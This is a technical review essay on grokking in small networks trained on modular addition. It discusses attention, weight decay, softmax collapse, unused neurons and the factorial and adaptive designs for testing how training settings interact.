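Width therefore has different effects at different attention rates. At a rate of 0, a widened network should still use the pizza. At a rate slightly above the boundary for a narrow network, widening alone can change a clock into a pizza. Even ordinary attention (a rate of 1) didn't guarantee a clock, since Zhong and colleagues found a pizza there after several attempts at a width of 1,024. These changes don't show up in accuracy, because every network on the map scored 100% on held-out questions.

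They suggest that the linear layers gain more from extra width than attention does. That is plausible, but their "width" setting changed the length of the token vectors, the size of each attention head and the number of hidden units all at once. Varying only the number of hidden units would test this more directly.

The map also leaves out many successful networks. Zhong and colleagues included only those whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which was 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some excluded networks had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves. Some of these embeddings could still be mixtures of a few frequencies, so the excluded networks didn't necessarily lack Fourier features. But non-circular embeddings appeared at low attention rates and became more common with depth,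 so attention and depth may also affect which networks the map includes.

All these transformers were trained with a weight decay of 2, a learning rate of 0.001 and 80% of the pairs, so the map can't show whether those settings move the boundary. Training time might also matter. In one network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually disappeared. If a lower learning rate slowed that change, a network stopped at the same update could look like a pizza even though more training would turn it into a clock.

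Even in a simple network, the way two numbers enter can change the result. Zhong and colleagues compared networks with one hidden layer that either added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. Networks that placed them side by side were more likely to have non-circular embeddings, and their scores usually depended much less on the distance between a and b. Attention is therefore only one of several possible architectural causes.

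### Does attention concentrate the frequencies?

Manir and Rupa measured the share of the embedding's energy in its five strongest frequencies after grokking. It was 98.5% for their transformer, 74.7% for an MLP with GELU units and 75.6% for one with ReLU units. They suggested that attention acts as "an implicit sparsity-promoting mechanism" and produces a cleaner solution, but the transformer and the MLPs differed in much more than attention.

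| | Transformer | GELU MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest frequencies | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum |
| Weight decay | 5 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Layers | One transformer layer | Four hidden layers |
| Layer normalisation | Yes | No |
| Input | Two tokens with positions | Sum of two embeddings |
| Seeds | 1 | 1 |

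The transformer's list includes frequency 0, a constant that all residues share. It carries no information about the input, so it shouldn't count as a Fourier feature for addition. Leaving it out would probably not close the gap, though, because the transformer would still be more concentrated unless the constant held roughly nine-tenths of its energy.

Weight decay is a more serious rival explanation. Between fitting and generalising, the transformer had a decay time of 60 and the GELU MLP had one of about 8, after the correction for momentum. If decay removes the weaker frequencies, it had much more opportunity to do so in the transformer. The ReLU MLP provides some evidence against this. If its weight decay was also 0.001, its decay time was 24, three times the GELU MLP's, yet the two networks had almost the same concentration.

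Other studies give mixed support to attention as the cause. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer MLPs use nearly all the available frequencies, about half the number of residues, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. He and colleagues trained their MLP with AdamW, and it also used every frequency. The optimiser alone therefore doesn't seem to produce a concentrated embedding, at least when the network is trained on the whole table.

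However, the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with only six of the 29 frequencies for modulus 59, so ordinary attention isn't necessary for a network to rely on few frequencies. Layer normalisation isn't necessary either, since the network had none. The network shared its optimiser, strong weight decay and most of its architecture with the ordinary transformer, and any of these could have contributed to its reliance on few frequencies.

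The comparison between Manir and Rupa's networks can't separate these explanations, but a few further sets of runs could.

| Change | Keep fixed | Possible cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or constant attention | Everything else in the transformer | Attention |
| Weight decay of 0.5 or 5 in the transformer | Attention, optimiser and learning rate | Strength of decay |
| AdamW or gradient descent with momentum in the MLP | Architecture and decay per update | Optimiser |
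| With or without layer normalisation in the MLP | Optimiser, depth and decay | Normalisation |
| One or four hidden layers in the MLP | Optimiser, width and decay | Depth |
| Embeddings added or side by side in the MLP | Optimiser, depth and decay | Form of the input |

The first two changes are worth combining, because attention and strong decay might each be enough to concentrate the frequencies. If so, removing attention at a weight decay of 5 would change nothing, even if removing it at 0.5 had a large effect. Testing all four combinations with five seeds each would take 20 runs.

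Each network should be measured when it groks and again after the same additional decay time. If networks were measured only when they grok, one that groks sooner could look less concentrated just because decay has had less time to act. The measurements should exclude frequency 0 and include both the purity of individual units and the number of frequencies in the whole network.

If Manir and Rupa saved the final weights of the transformers in their weight-decay sweep, measuring those embeddings could answer part of the question without new training. It would show whether concentration increases with weight decay when the architecture stays the same.

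## Can a single ablation misidentify the cause of clean-up?

In the standard account, weight decay removes the memorised solution once the network has a general circuit that fits the training data equally well with smaller weights. The usual evidence is an ablation. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay (λ = 0), keeping everything else unchanged, and it didn't grok.

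The run without weight decay can't test whether decay causes clean-up, because the network failed at an earlier stage. Excluded loss (the training error after removing the key frequencies) never rose, which Nanda and colleagues took as suggesting that the general circuit hadn't formed. The ablation is therefore evidence that decay helped this network build the circuit. Testing whether decay also removes the memorised part would require leaving it on until the circuit exists, then switching it off.

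Nanda and colleagues also report that weaker decay made grokking slower, but their printed figures show the opposite, with about 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at λ = 1 and 20,000 at λ = 3. The first and last figures look swapped. Swapping them back gives decay times of about 6, 5 to 10, and 9, which fits the decay-time law. By that law, the same network would need 50,000 to 100,000 epochs at λ = 0.1, so it would seem unable to grok if training stopped at 40,000, as in the main experiment. At λ = 0, decay time never advances, so any grokking must have another cause, which may act much more slowly, as the division run of Power and colleagues suggests.

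Dropout can also take the place of weight decay. Some of Nanda and colleagues' networks exceeded 99.95% held-out accuracy with a dropout rate of 0.5, but without the sparse embeddings that usually mark clean-up. Their embeddings were spread over many frequencies, with Gini scores of 0.20 to 0.26 (0 means evenly spread and 1 means fully concentrated), compared with 0.68 to 0.78 for networks trained with weight decay on a similar modulus, 109. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training and more redundancy.

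### What does decay remove?

According to He and colleagues, decay instead prunes the weaker frequencies in each unit while the strongest one grows. In their account, the memorised solution is already a distorted Fourier solution, in which each unit carries several frequencies. They trained a network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with λ = 2. Held-out loss fell sharply in the stage that ended around update 10,000. The weights were still growing overall during that stage, unlike those in Nanda and colleagues' network.

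Decay had enough time to do this pruning. At the paper's learning rate of 0.0001, 10,000 updates amount to a decay time of 2, which shrinks a weight to 14% of its size if no gradient sustains it. But He and colleagues infer the role of decay from several measures that changed together while decay was on, and their measure of sparsity is a ratio. Suppose a unit's strongest frequency has an energy of 1 and the others have a total of 1, so its share is 50%. The share rises to 90% if the others shrink to a ninth of their energy, or if the strongest grows ninefold while the others stay the same. Because the weights were growing, only the absolute energy of the weaker frequencies could show how much decay had removed.

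In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out the same ambiguity in their own measure, the Fourier share, which is the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In that window, every network kept all its training pairs correct and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. The Fourier share rose only from about 0.02 to 0.12. The remaining activity isn't necessarily memorisation, because even an ideal network with squaring units would have a share of only 0.40, since squaring also produces patterns in a − b, 2a and 2b.

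At each stage, a new output layer was also fitted to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. It reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did. The hidden features were therefore good enough to generalise from while the network was still failing on held-out pairs. Some of the delay that researchers attribute to clean-up may come from the output layer being slow to use these features.

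Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's main experiment can't show whether weight decay was necessary, because every run used it. Their optimiser also took unusual gradient steps, which stayed the same length however small the gradient became. But adding their refit to a no-decay ablation would be useful, because it could distinguish a network with no useful features from one that has them but doesn't use them.

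### Grokking without weight decay

In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues studied grokking without weight decay in a transformer like the one Power and colleagues used for division. The model fitted the training set by about update 300 but began to generalise only after update 100,000. In between, training went through cycles that Thilak and colleagues call slingshots. In each cycle, the output layer's weights grew quickly while the features barely changed, then the training loss spiked, the features changed rapidly and the weight growth levelled off. In their runs without explicit regularisation, grokking happened almost only at the start of a slingshot.

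Slingshots seem to come from the way Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. When the training loss is tiny, so are the gradients, and the division magnifies them. A small constant in the divisor, ε, limits this. Thilak and colleagues show that a simplified optimiser on a bowl-shaped loss is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001, raising ε from 0.00000001 to 0.00001 raises this limit from 0.00002 to 0.02. In the division experiment, slingshots became rarer as ε increased. At the largest value, 0.00001, the model had no slingshots and did not generalise within 500,000 updates.

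Raising ε removes the slingshots, but it also slows the rest of training. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, Adam no longer magnifies them and the network almost stops learning. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that too large an ε could stop grokking in this way. The effect on grokking could therefore come from losing the slingshots or from the slower training, and this ablation can't separate the two.

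Slingshots also have substitutes. With weight decay, Thilak and colleagues' transformer generalised about as well and much sooner, without clear slingshots. Fixing the length of the output layer's weights and inputs also worked. Thilak and colleagues suggest that all three help by stopping the weights from growing without limit. Suppressing slingshots may therefore make them look essential at λ = 0 but irrelevant with weight decay on.

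When models trained without weight decay fail to grok, Prieto and colleagues trace many of the failures to a rounding problem they call softmax collapse. The cross-entropy loss uses softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves it at 1. Once a wrong answer's score is more than about 16 below the correct answer's, its exponential no longer changes the computed sum. When this happens to all the wrong answers, the computed loss is exactly zero and the correct answer's score no longer produces a gradient.

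The scores become that large because a network that has fitted its training set can lower its loss by scaling up all its scores, without changing any answer. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the scores by c^L. After fitting, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the weights, especially in the later layers.

Prieto and colleagues tested several changes without weight decay, mostly on arithmetic modulo 113.

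| Change | What it does | Result without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit softmax | Postpones the rounding error | Helps at some dataset sizes, but not with only 40% of the pairs |
| StableMax instead of softmax | Replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly | The network groks |
| Penalty on the size of the scores | Discourages scaling up | The network groks |
| ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad") | Removes the part of the gradient that only rescales the weights | The network generalises with almost no delay |

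Without weight decay, a network with two hidden layers trained with softmax on 40% of the pairs stayed at chance on held-out examples. With StableMax, the same network grokked while its weights grew substantially. Removing weight decay can therefore prevent grokking under one loss function and not under another. Grokking also does not require the weights to shrink, at least in this network.

Unlike a slingshot or a penalty, StableMax replaces decay without putting pressure on the memorised solution. It only removes an obstacle to further learning. If softmax collapse stops a no-decay run, the failure is weak evidence about whether decay is needed to remove memorisation. However, rounding in the softmax can't explain every failure. Prieto and colleagues found that with squared-error loss, which has no softmax, shallow networks could generalise without decay, but networks with more than one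 hidden layer did not.

The output weights of a network that grokked with StableMax were concentrated on a few frequencies, much like those of Nanda and colleagues' network. Prieto and colleagues call these "very superficial results", but they suggest that Fourier sparsity doesn't require weight decay. The results don't show what happened to the memorised part. Since the weights grew, the memorised part may have stayed the same size and done less harm to accuracy as the general solution got larger.

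### Three ways for a neuron to fall out of use

The clearest example of substitutable causes concerns the number of neurons that a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures this from the outgoing weights. If a_j is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

Four neurons with outgoing weights of equal size have an effective number of 4, while four with sizes of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective number of 36/12 = 3. Participation is the effective number divided by the number of neurons in the layer, so it is 1 when all the neurons have outgoing weights of the same size.

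The main network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learned addition modulo 31 with Adam and coupled weight decay. After grokking, its first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons, and about 84 of the 256 were nearly unused. Rescaling the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights, so that every neuron received an equally strong signal, raised the effective number to 254. Both networks still used the Fourier method, and average held-out accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The contrast was smaller, about 108 to 205 neurons, under a different measure based on how much removing one neuron changed the correct answer's score.

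*Grokking Can Be Steered* explains the difference with one condition. A neuron stays in use if its gradient signal is large compared with the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. Three terms can supply this non-gradient part.

Coupled decay adds λθ to the gradient. For a weight of 0.1 and λ = 0.001, this term is 0.0001. If the gradient is steady at 0.01, decay makes up about 1% of the total and hardly matters. If the gradient is only 0.000001, decay makes up nearly all of it. Adam then scales this total up to a step of normal size, which pushes the weight towards zero.

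In a transformer trained with AdamW, the competing term was ε, the small constant in the denominator of the update. When AdamW also decayed the parameters of the normalisation layers, some neurons' gradients became so small that ε dominated the denominator. Their gradient steps shrank, but the decoupled decay continued as before. The third route is decay of a gain, a trainable number that multiplies a neuron's signal. If the gradient is too weak to maintain the gain, decay gradually shrinks it and weakens the neuron's signal.

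The table gives the participation for each route, averaged over five seeds.

| Competing term | Standard training | Gradients equalised | Only the competing term rescaled | Gradients equalised, ratio to the term kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled decay | 0.606 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.574 |
| Adam's ε | 0.609 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.818 |
| Decay of a gain | 0.366 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.343 |

The last two columns test the condition. If only the ratio matters, rescaling the competing term separately for each neuron should bring the unused neurons back into use even with the gradients unchanged, and equalising the gradients while preserving each neuron's ratio should have no effect. Both predictions hold for coupled decay and the gain. For ε, preserving the ratio removed only about half the effect, so the condition doesn't fully explain that route.

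An experimenter can remove one cause of clean-up and still find unused neurons because another cause remains. The AdamW transformer had no coupled decay, yet its participation was 0.609, almost the same as the main network's 0.606. When AdamW didn't decay the normalisation parameters, participation was 0.91. The transformer and the main network differ in many other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled ablation. But if someone switched a single network from coupled to decoupled decay and saw the same result, they could wrongly conclude that coupled decay had never emptied neurons.

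Varying the strength of weight decay can also mislead, by making decay look almost irrelevant when it isn't. Across a grid of learning rates and weight decays, the main network's participation stayed between 0.53 and 0.63, but rescaling the decay separately for each neuron raised it to 0.99. Changing λ for the whole network probably had little effect because it leaves the inequality between neurons in place.

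### Unused neurons and memorisation

Neurons fall out of use at about the same time as clean-up is supposed to happen. In the main network, participation was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training set and between 0.59 and 0.67 when held-out accuracy reached 95%. After that it changed by at most 0.05. The fall in participation could be mistaken for a measure of how much memorisation the network had removed.

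But the number of neurons in use measures how widely the network spreads its solution, not whether that solution still contains memorisation. The network with equalised gradients generalised with almost every neuron in use. So did a network trained with Nero, an optimiser that normalises each neuron's gradient separately and needs no weight decay. The Nero network reached 98.5% held-out accuracy with a participation of 0.986.

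The number of neurons in use can also change after grokking. When the experimenters switched on equalisation in a network that had already grokked, participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and held-out accuracy stayed above 98%. In another test, they deleted the nearly unused neurons without reducing accuracy on addition, but the network then took 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction, compared with 652 when it kept them as spare capacity.

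*Grokking Can Be Steered* also includes a measure closer to leftover memorisation, the size of the weights along directions that don't affect the network's outputs on the training set. At the end of training, this averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that grokked, and was between 26 and 135 for those that only memorised. Some of the failures used feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights and so doesn't follow the true gradient. The paper suggests that such a signal can maintain weights that decay would otherwise remove. Decay may therefore be insufficient for grokking as well as unnecessary. However, the measure didn't predict the outcomes of individual runs under the same learning rule.

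### A two-by-two test

A better test of clean-up would start with a network that has the general circuit but hasn't yet lost its memorised part. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, that point came at about epoch 9,400. An experimenter could train a network with decay up to the equivalent point, save its weights, and continue training from them under each of the four combinations of decay on or off and a second pressure on or off. The penalty on the size of the scores would be a good second pressure, because it led to grokking without decay and acts on outputs instead of weights. All the runs should use StableMax from the beginning, so that softmax collapse can't stop the runs without decay.

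The experiment should measure something more specific than held-out accuracy. The experimenter can split the output scores into the part that uses the key frequencies (the Fourier part) and the remainder, then track the absolute size of each. Clean-up has happened if the remainder shrinks both in absolute terms and relative to the Fourier part, since the penalty could shrink both parts equally. If the Fourier part grows while the remainder stays the same, the network has not removed its memorised solution, even though that solution now makes up a smaller share of the output.

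| Neither | Decay only | Penalty only | Both | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | Clean-up | No clean-up | Clean-up | Decay causes clean-up in this setup, and the penalty can't replace it |
| No clean-up | No clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up | The penalty causes clean-up, and decay mattered only earlier, if at all |
| No clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up | Either pressure is enough |
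| No clean-up | No clean-up | No clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up needs both pressures |
| Clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up | Clean-up | Ordinary training is enough without either |
| No clean-up | No clean-up | No clean-up | No clean-up | Another cause is missing, or the runs were too short |

The first result would support the standard account much more directly than the existing ablation does. If the fifth result occurs, the pressures might still change how quickly clean-up happens, so the experimenter should also record its timing.

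Nanda and colleagues' main network took another 4,600 epochs to finish clean-up, which is a decay time of 4.6. The runs with weight decay should last at least twice that long. The runs without it should last several times longer still, because whatever drives clean-up in its place may act more slowly. With five starting networks, the test would need 20 continuations.

The experimenter should also count the unused neurons in all four conditions. Decay might empty neurons in a run where the penalty alone would have removed the memorised part. The emptied neurons and the removal of the memorised part would then have different causes, and each outcome would need its own two-by-two table.

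## Which experimental designs reveal interactions, and what do they cost?

The two-by-two test of clean-up is small because it varies only two pressures. Studying how width, data fraction, learning rate and weight decay act together involves far more combinations. With the three widths and four levels of each other setting that Kataria used, there are 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192 combinations per task. Changing one factor at a time takes only 12 runs: the baseline, two other widths, and three other levels of each remaining setting.

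Changing one setting at a time takes twelve runs, which measure the baseline result and 11 changes from it but no interactions. The full grid gives an overall average and the same 11 changes averaged over the other settings. It also gives 45 numbers for interactions between pairs of settings, 81 for sets of three and 54 for all four together. Most of the grid's runs therefore go toward estimating interactions among three or four settings, which may be too small to matter. Designs with fewer runs give up some of this detail.

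### Every run counts towards every effect

The simplest way to save runs is to test each setting at only two levels, low and high. Four settings then have 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and running all of them is a full two-level factorial design. To estimate the effect of weight decay, the experimenter subtracts the average of the eight runs with low decay from the average of the eight with high decay. Grouping the same 16 runs differently gives the effect of the learning rate, as well as every other main effect and interaction.

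Let σ² be the variance of a single run's outcome across random seeds. An average of eight runs has variance σ²/8, so the estimated effect, which is the difference between two such averages, has variance σ²/8 + σ²/8 = σ²/4. A one-factor comparison of two single runs has variance 2σ², eight times as large. The eightfold difference overstates the factorial's advantage because the factorial uses more runs, so the table also includes a one-factor design with 16 runs.

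| Design | Runs | Variance of each estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time, one run per condition | 5 | 2σ² |
| One factor at a time, four baseline runs and three of each change | 16 | 0.58σ² |
| Full two-level factorial | 16 | 0.25σ² |

Matching the factorial's precision would take 36 one-factor runs, 12 at the baseline and six for each of the four changes. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) gives a general error formula for least-squares fits, which leads to the same σ²/4 for the factorial.

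Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. The interaction contrast compares four groups of four runs, so its variance is 4 × σ²/4 = σ², and its standard error is twice that of a main effect.

The extra precision of a factorial design matters more for some outcomes than for others. Grokking times in Kataria's repeat runs typically varied by about 8% between seeds, while some settings changed them tenfold. One pair of runs is enough to detect an effect that large, so the main benefit of a factorial design is revealing interactions. Success rates near a boundary vary much more, so the extra precision matters there too.

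A design that tests only two values of a setting can miss a range between them where the network groks. In Manir and Rupa's sweep, their four-layer network grokked at weight decays from 0.0001 to 0.001 but failed to grok at 0.00001 and 0.002. A design that tested only 0.00001 and 0.002 would show no effect of weight decay. Adding a few runs in the middle of every range guards against this and takes little extra compute.

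### Half the runs, and what they merge

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. For four settings, a half fraction can consist of the eight combinations with an even number of high levels. The table lists these runs and two products of their settings, with −1 for low and +1 for high.

| Run | D | H | η | λ | D × η | H × λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
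| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

To estimate an interaction, the experimenter compares the runs where the product is +1 with those where it is −1. The last two columns are identical, so D × η and H × λ share one comparison. It estimates the sum of the two interactions, and no analysis of these eight runs can separate them. Statisticians call this aliasing. The design also aliases H × η with D × λ, and D × H with η × λ. Each main effect is aliased only with an interaction among the other three settings, which experimenters usually assume is small.

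Kataria's coefficients can illustrate the damage, but nobody has run this half fraction, and the signs of the printed coefficients conflict with Kataria's description of them. Multiplying a coefficient by half the logarithmic range of each setting converts it to the −1 to +1 scale. For D × η, this gives 0.50 × 0.587 × 1.70, which leaves the coefficient at about 0.50.

| Merged interactions | First | Second | What the half fraction would estimate |
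|---|---|---|---|
| D × η and H × λ | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| H × η and D × λ | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

On this scale, the contrast is four times the coefficient. A D × η interaction of 0.50 therefore means that raising the learning rate from its lowest to its highest level speeds up grokking 7.4 times as much with little data as with plentiful data. Attributing the merged 0.23 to D × η alone would give a factor of 2.5 instead. Attributing the merged 0.79 to H × η alone would give a factor of 24, when the true factor is 5.2. If H × λ had been −0.50, it would have cancelled D × η, and the pair would have looked like no interaction.

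Running the other eight combinations separates the merged effects, because in those runs the merged estimates are differences instead of sums, 0.77 and 0.03. Averaging 0.23 and 0.77 recovers the 0.50. If interactions among three or more settings are negligible, three well-chosen extra runs are enough. The resulting 11 runs can determine all 11 unknowns (the overall average, four main effects and six pairwise interactions), though less precisely than the full 16.

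Half fractions suit five settings better than four. With 16 of the 32 combinations, the experimenter can estimate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions separately, again assuming that interactions among three or more settings are negligible. Those 15 effects and the overall mean use up all 16 runs, so measuring the noise requires repeat runs.

Ho, Liu and colleagues used the eight-run design outside grokking in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026). They added four optional components to an AI coding agent that writes input files for a physics simulator: a document search, a compulsory check before finishing, an optional check during the work, and a sheet of notes. They ran each of the design's eight combinations three times. On the validation tasks, the search lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other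 component changed it by more than 0.011.

Ho and colleagues rejected one-factor ablation because it would miss an interaction in which the search and the compulsory check help only together. Their half-fraction design cannot separate that interaction from the one between the optional check and the notes. The combined estimate, calculated from their printed averages, is −0.010, about the size of the smaller main effects. That could mean that neither interaction exists, or that two larger ones nearly cancel. They then tested a ninth combination, with everything except the search. The main effects predicted a score of 0.923, and the agent scored 0.911, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. This test added only one combination, and a large gap would have exposed an interaction that the main effects missed.

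### Drawing a phase diagram

A factorial design measures effects, but finding where grokking begins and ends requires testing many levels of a few settings. Pracher and colleagues spaced 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each learning rate was about 9% higher than the last and each weight decay about 7% higher. Logarithmic spacing suits settings that act multiplicatively, and a boundary where the product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) is constant appears as a straight line on logarithmic axes. For each weight decay, the team placed the boundary at the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the last learning rate that led to memorisation and the first that led to grokking.

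*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* used whole-number weight decays from 0 to 9. Its runs on the smallest dataset lasted 150,000 updates, so with a learning rate of 0.001, even a weight decay of 1 gives a decay time of 150. If the network needs a decay time of only a few units to grok, the boundary between memorisation and grokking lies between weight decays of 0 and 1, where the sweep has no runs.

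The labels on a map also depend on the chosen thresholds. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* counts a run as generalising only if its final training and held-out accuracies both reach 95%. It labels such a run comprehension if held-out accuracy was at least 50% when training accuracy reached 95%, and grokking if it was lower. A run at 49% at that point counts as grokking even if it generalises fully a few updates later. If the experimenter stores the accuracy curves, anyone can redraw the map with other thresholds without retraining.

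A fixed number of updates gives the cells of a map very different amounts of decay. In the larger grid of Pracher and colleagues, 24,000 updates give a decay time of 0.012 in one corner and 4,800 in the opposite one. Stopping every run at the same decay time is fairer and can also take fewer updates in total. Running all 16 combinations of Kataria's four learning rates and four weight decays to the sweep's limit of 150,000 updates each takes 2.4 million updates. If each run instead stopped at a decay time of 20, but never before 10,000 updates so that fast settings still had time to fit their examples, the total would be only about 500,000, even though the slowest run would last 200,000. Under the same rule, the full grid of 192 combinations would take about 5.9 million updates, roughly as many as 40 runs at the old limit.

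A limit of 20 decay times per run would have covered Kataria's slowest repeat runs at low weight decay, which needed 17. It would be too short near the smallest workable training set, where Varma and colleagues' network needed thousands of decay times. A map that includes the data fraction needs its longest runs near that size, and that size will change if the limit does.

### Seeds or finer steps?

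Once a grid is fine enough, adding seeds is more informative than making it finer. If grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, a seed that takes 8% longer shifts the boundary by about 8% in learning rate, roughly one step on the grid of Pracher and colleagues. Seeds may vary less in their network than in Kataria's, but with a single seed, differences this small partly reflect the random starting point. The same 7,560 runs could have covered every second learning rate and every second weight decay, with four seeds per combination.

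Several seeds turn a sharp border into a probability. Verma fitted a logistic curve to the outcomes of 210 runs, which can be written as

P(grok) = 1/(1 + (λc/λ)^s)

Here λc is the weight decay at which half the runs grok, and s measures how sharply the chance of grokking, P, rises with weight decay. The information a run gives about λc is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 where half the runs grok and 0.01 where 99% do. Extra seeds are therefore about 25 times as useful at λc as at a weight decay where 99% of runs grok.

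Verma's comparison of model sizes used ten seeds at each of three weight decays: 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If all ten seeds fail at 0.01 and all ten succeed at 0.1, the border between failure and success could be anywhere between those two values, and running more seeds at the same values won't locate it. Verma calls this part of the study underpowered and plans a denser grid with at least 20 seeds per cell.

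### Spreading the runs out, or letting them follow the results

When two settings act through their product, a grid tests many of the same products more than once. Kataria's 16 combinations of learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ) contain only about seven different values of ηλ. A space-filling sample spreads the runs more evenly. In the usual kind, a Latin hypercube, the experimenter divides each setting's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. Sixteen runs then give 16 different learning rates, 16 different weight decays and probably 16 different products. This sample works well for fitting a smooth formula such as Kataria's. A grid is better for testing whether only the product matters, because it includes runs with the same ηλ but different values of η.

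Shyamal and colleagues study a random alternative, in which each unit in an experiment receives each treatment with a chosen probability. They prove that a probability of one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any fixed order. In a training sweep, the experimenter would toss a coin to choose the level of each setting. With ten settings, they could estimate the 56 quantities in a model with pairwise interactions without running all 1,024 combinations. With four settings, 16 random runs would miss between five and six of the 16 combinations on average, so a planned factorial is better. The method comes from biology, where assembling a particular combination of gene edits is laborious, whereas a training script can produce any combination equally easily.

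Adaptive sampling chooses new runs based on the results of earlier ones. An experimenter can find where grokking begins at one weight decay by training at a middle learning rate, checking which side of the boundary the run falls on, and repeating this on the remaining half of the range. This finds a single boundary among 84 learning rates in at most seven runs, so 90 weight decays need about 630 runs instead of 7,560 for the full grid.

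Halving the interval works only if the outcome changes once along the line. The maps of Pracher and colleagues have a second border at high learning rates, where training becomes unstable. They also excluded a detached island of results at large step sizes when they traced the main boundary. A search by halving could miss such an island or mistake it for the border, so a coarse grid should come first. A single unlucky seed can send the search into the wrong half, so each step near the border needs a few seeds.

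Other methods aim to find the best combination. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for online shops, which can't test every combination of page elements or products. The method samples some combinations, predicts the results of the others and discards weak levels of each factor. It then tests the remaining combinations in rounds, dropping the worse ones as it goes. On a problem built from shopping records, with 1,680 product bundles, it found better bundles than standard alternatives did, especially when the budget was small or the data noisy.

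Wen and colleagues predict untested combinations by assuming that a few hidden patterns explain the whole table of results. In the simplest case, each result is a product of one number per factor, which for grokking times means no interaction on a log scale. Their method could help find the fastest setting, but it is a poor way to study why networks fail because it stops sampling the levels at which they fail.

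### Skipping cells after two failures

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* tests increasing weight decays at each learning rate, starting from zero. It stops after two confusion results in a row and labels the remaining, higher weight decays as confusion without testing them. The paper justifies this with earlier findings that loss is often convex in weight decay, so once loss starts to rise with weight decay, it keeps rising.

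That reasoning is sound when the failures come from too much weight decay, but not when they come from too little, because stronger decay might then help. All 28 of Kataria's diverged runs had a high learning rate and low weight decay. If a learning rate fails at decays of 0 and 1 because the decay is too weak, the rule labels the other eight values as failures without testing them. Every cell for a given dataset also shares one seed and one set of starting weights, so the two failures aren't independent evidence.

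A safer version would show skipped cells in a separate colour and run a random sample of them. If 20 sampled cells all match their assumed labels, the experimenter can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the skipped cells are wrong.

### When one factor at a time is enough

One-factor experiments let the experimenter learn from each run before starting the next, and a handful of runs can show which settings matter at all. They work well when effects are much larger than the noise and interactions are either few or too weak to reverse an effect.

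One-factor-at-a-time ablations are enough to support some claims. A single network that groks without weight decay refutes the claim that grokking always requires it, regardless of how weight decay interacts with other settings. An ablation can also show that a change stops grokking in one particular setup, though the result may not hold in others.

Choosing a good setting is easier than explaining it, as Kataria's coefficients again illustrate. Suppose all four settings start at their lowest levels. Taking the unreported interactions as zero, the formula predicts these speed-ups when each setting rises alone to its highest level:

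| Setting raised alone | Predicted speed-up |
|---|---|
| Data fraction | 63 times |
| Learning rate | 34 times |
| Weight decay | 11 times |
| Width | 1.9 times |

A one-factor experiment with five runs would correctly indicate that all four changes help. Raising all four settings together gives the second-fastest of the 16 combinations, only 13% slower than the best. But multiplying the four individual speed-ups predicts that grokking will be 45,000 times as fast, almost 60 times the speed-up of about 770 that the formula gives with interactions included.

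An adaptive version keeps each change that helps before trying the next. If the experimenter tests the learning rate last, the formula predicts that raising it now slows grokking by 13%, so they keep the low value and reach the best combination. But a difference of 13% is close to the noise in a single comparison.

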